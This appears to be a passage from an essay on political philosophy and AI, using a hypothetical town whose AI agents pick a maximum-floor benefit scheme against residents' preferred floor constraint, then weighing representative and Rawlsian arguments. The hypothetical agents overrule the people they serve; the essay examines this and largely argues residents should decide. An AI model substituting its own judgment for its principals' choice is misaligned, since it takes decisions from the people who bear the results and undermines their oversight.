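Suppose a town of 1,000 households asks a group of AI agents to choose among benefit schemes that would produce the four distributions in the booklet. The residents favour a floor constraint of $13,000, which selects distribution 3. The agents choose to maximise the floor, which selects distribution 4.

| Income class | Households | Residents' choice | Agents' choice | Change |
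|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | $31,000 | $21,000 | −$10,000 |
| Medium high | 100 | $24,000 | $20,000 | −$4,000 |
| Medium | 500 | $21,000 | $19,000 | −$2,000 |
| Medium low | 250 | $16,000 | $16,000 | None |
| Low | 100 | $14,000 | $15,000 | +$1,000 |

The agents may have made an error that a comprehension test could reveal, such as misunderstanding what a floor constraint does. They may also be biased by their training. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, describe one way this can happen. Developers often combine many people's ratings of a model's answers into a single standard, and the majority's preferences then crowd out the minority's. If the town switched to another company's model and got a different answer, bias would be a likely explanation. Finally, the agents may be right, in which case the residents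 should reconsider.

A defender of representation would say the town should follow the residents either way. They will live with the result, and 650 of the 1,000 households would lose money under a rule they had rejected. Neuman, who wants models only to advise, argues that a government can't meet its duty to consult people by asking a model what they would say.

A defender of Rawls would reply that the residents' choice would leave the poorest 100 households $1,000 worse off, and that extra income for richer households can't make up for this, however few households lose. If the residents knew their own incomes when they chose, their majority may show only that most of them expected to gain.

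But this defender has little reason to let the agents overrule the town. Rawls puts equal basic liberties, including political ones, before the difference principle. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that his principles are meant for the basic structure of society, and that scholars disagree about which institutions belong to it. A town's tax and benefit system more plausibly belongs to it than a private charity's fund does. A Rawlsian who welcomes the agents' vote for the maximum floor would also have to explain why the Gemini groups' votes for the floor constraint shouldn't count against the maximum floor.

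So the two defenders disagree more about what the residents should choose than about who should choose. The town could show residents the table, ask them to decide as if they didn't know their income, and ask again once they had looked up their own row. If they came to prefer distribution 4 and stood by it, the agents would have helped them correct their choice. The dispute might also be about how high the floor should be, since a floor constraint of $15,000 selects distribution 4 too.

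There is also a practical reason to involve the residents. In the production experiments, low earners who received transfers worked harder in later rounds if their group had chosen the principle, and produced less if the experimenters had imposed it. The groups with an imposed principle had no discussion either, so Frohlich and Oppenheimer can't tell whether the discussion or the vote made the difference. If agents chose a scheme on the town's behalf, the residents would have neither a discussion nor a vote.
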